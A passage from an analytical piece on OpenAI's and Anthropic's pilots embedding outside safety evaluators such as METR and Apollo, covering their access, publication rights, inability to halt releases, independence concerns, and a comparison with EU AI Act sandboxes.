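| OpenAI: Transluce | Gaps in OpenAI's own alignment tests | Only models, documents and researchers that OpenAI has approved |
| OpenAI: Goodfire | Models' internal workings during training | Mainly serves OpenAI's own researchers, but will publish findings |

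TecnoAndroid's *Anthropic apre Claude a METR* describes the limits on METR's work at Anthropic and reports that six METR employees will have access. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* describes what OpenAI's assessments cover. Depending on the task, OpenAI's assessors may see source code, training data and versions of a model saved during training.

This is deeper access than evaluators get when they test a finished model from outside, but NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) describes the pilot as much more restrictive than the "employee level" access Altman had promised. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that no assessor could read OpenAI's internal Slack messages and that only two of the four seemed free to talk to employees at all. OpenAI replied that assessors could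 ask to speak to other staff and that it expected to deepen the arrangements over time.

In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, the blogger Zvi welcomes the choice of assessors but concludes that the pilot does not fulfil Altman's pledge. That seems right on the published terms, because employees don't normally need permission for each colleague they speak to. Internal messages also matter for a safety assessment, since they can show whether staff raised a problem that never reached an official report.

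#### What they may publish

Publication has caused the most disagreement. Reuters' sources said that both companies were still seeking strict editorial control on 5 October, although Amodei had promised that evaluators could publish key findings without it. Three days later, Anthropic appeared to have softened its position, telling Reuters that evaluators it had worked with before controlled their own conclusions and what they published, but that it reserved the right to approve new evaluators' reports. OpenAI said it wanted to remove confidential information but not to approve whole reports.

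Apollo's terms show how this can work. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information, but not to remove a finding just because it is unfavourable. Apollo can publish what it learns from an employee only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm it, Apollo may say so and explain how the refusal limits its conclusions, so readers would know that something was missing but not what it was.

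A METR report of November 2026 illustrates the difficulty, although Anthropic says the work was separate from the embedded scheme. METR found that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. Anthropic removed much of the supporting material. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reports that Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish accepted that this made METR's work harder to check, but argued that the details were commercially sensitive and could help others speed up. Zvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* quotes METR as saying that the missing material included some of the findings that most influenced its conclusions about risk.

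#### What they may stop

The terms Anthropic and OpenAI have described concern access and reporting. They appear to leave every decision to pause training or delay a release with the developer, and Anthropic states that it remains responsible for the safety of its models. An embedded evaluator that discovered a serious danger could warn the company and later the public, whereas a sandbox authority could suspend the test.

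The evaluators' independence is also uncertain. Anthropic will pay for Accenture's work, and the two already run a joint business group, as Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* points out. In a public letter signed by more than 200 researchers, evaluators argue that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the companies they assess. Anthropic says evaluators should not own shares in a company they evaluate.

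Employees need to feel able to talk to evaluators as well. In October, OpenAI dismissed three employees for breaking its rules on sensitive information. Two of them believed they were really dismissed for how they had communicated with outside evaluators, according to CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026). OpenAI disputed this, but former colleagues told one of the two that they were now afraid to speak.

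Embedded evaluation and AI Act sandboxes have nearly opposite strengths. Embedded evaluators can study an unreleased model and the company developing it, but only on terms the company accepts. A sandbox authority has legal powers, but it supervises a single product and cannot publish the full exit report without the firm's agreement. METR may be able to tell the public more about Anthropic's models than the AI Office could about a sandbox project.

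The Commission could combine these strengths by appointing experienced evaluators as independent experts when it uses its power to evaluate models. The Commission would then choose the questions, and the developer would have to provide access. Because these evaluators would not need a developer's invitation, this would also ease a problem that METR and Redwood acknowledged after the Hugging Face investigation. They stood by their findings, but said the risk of deterring developers from inviting outsiders again had influenced how they drafted, edited and redacted their report.
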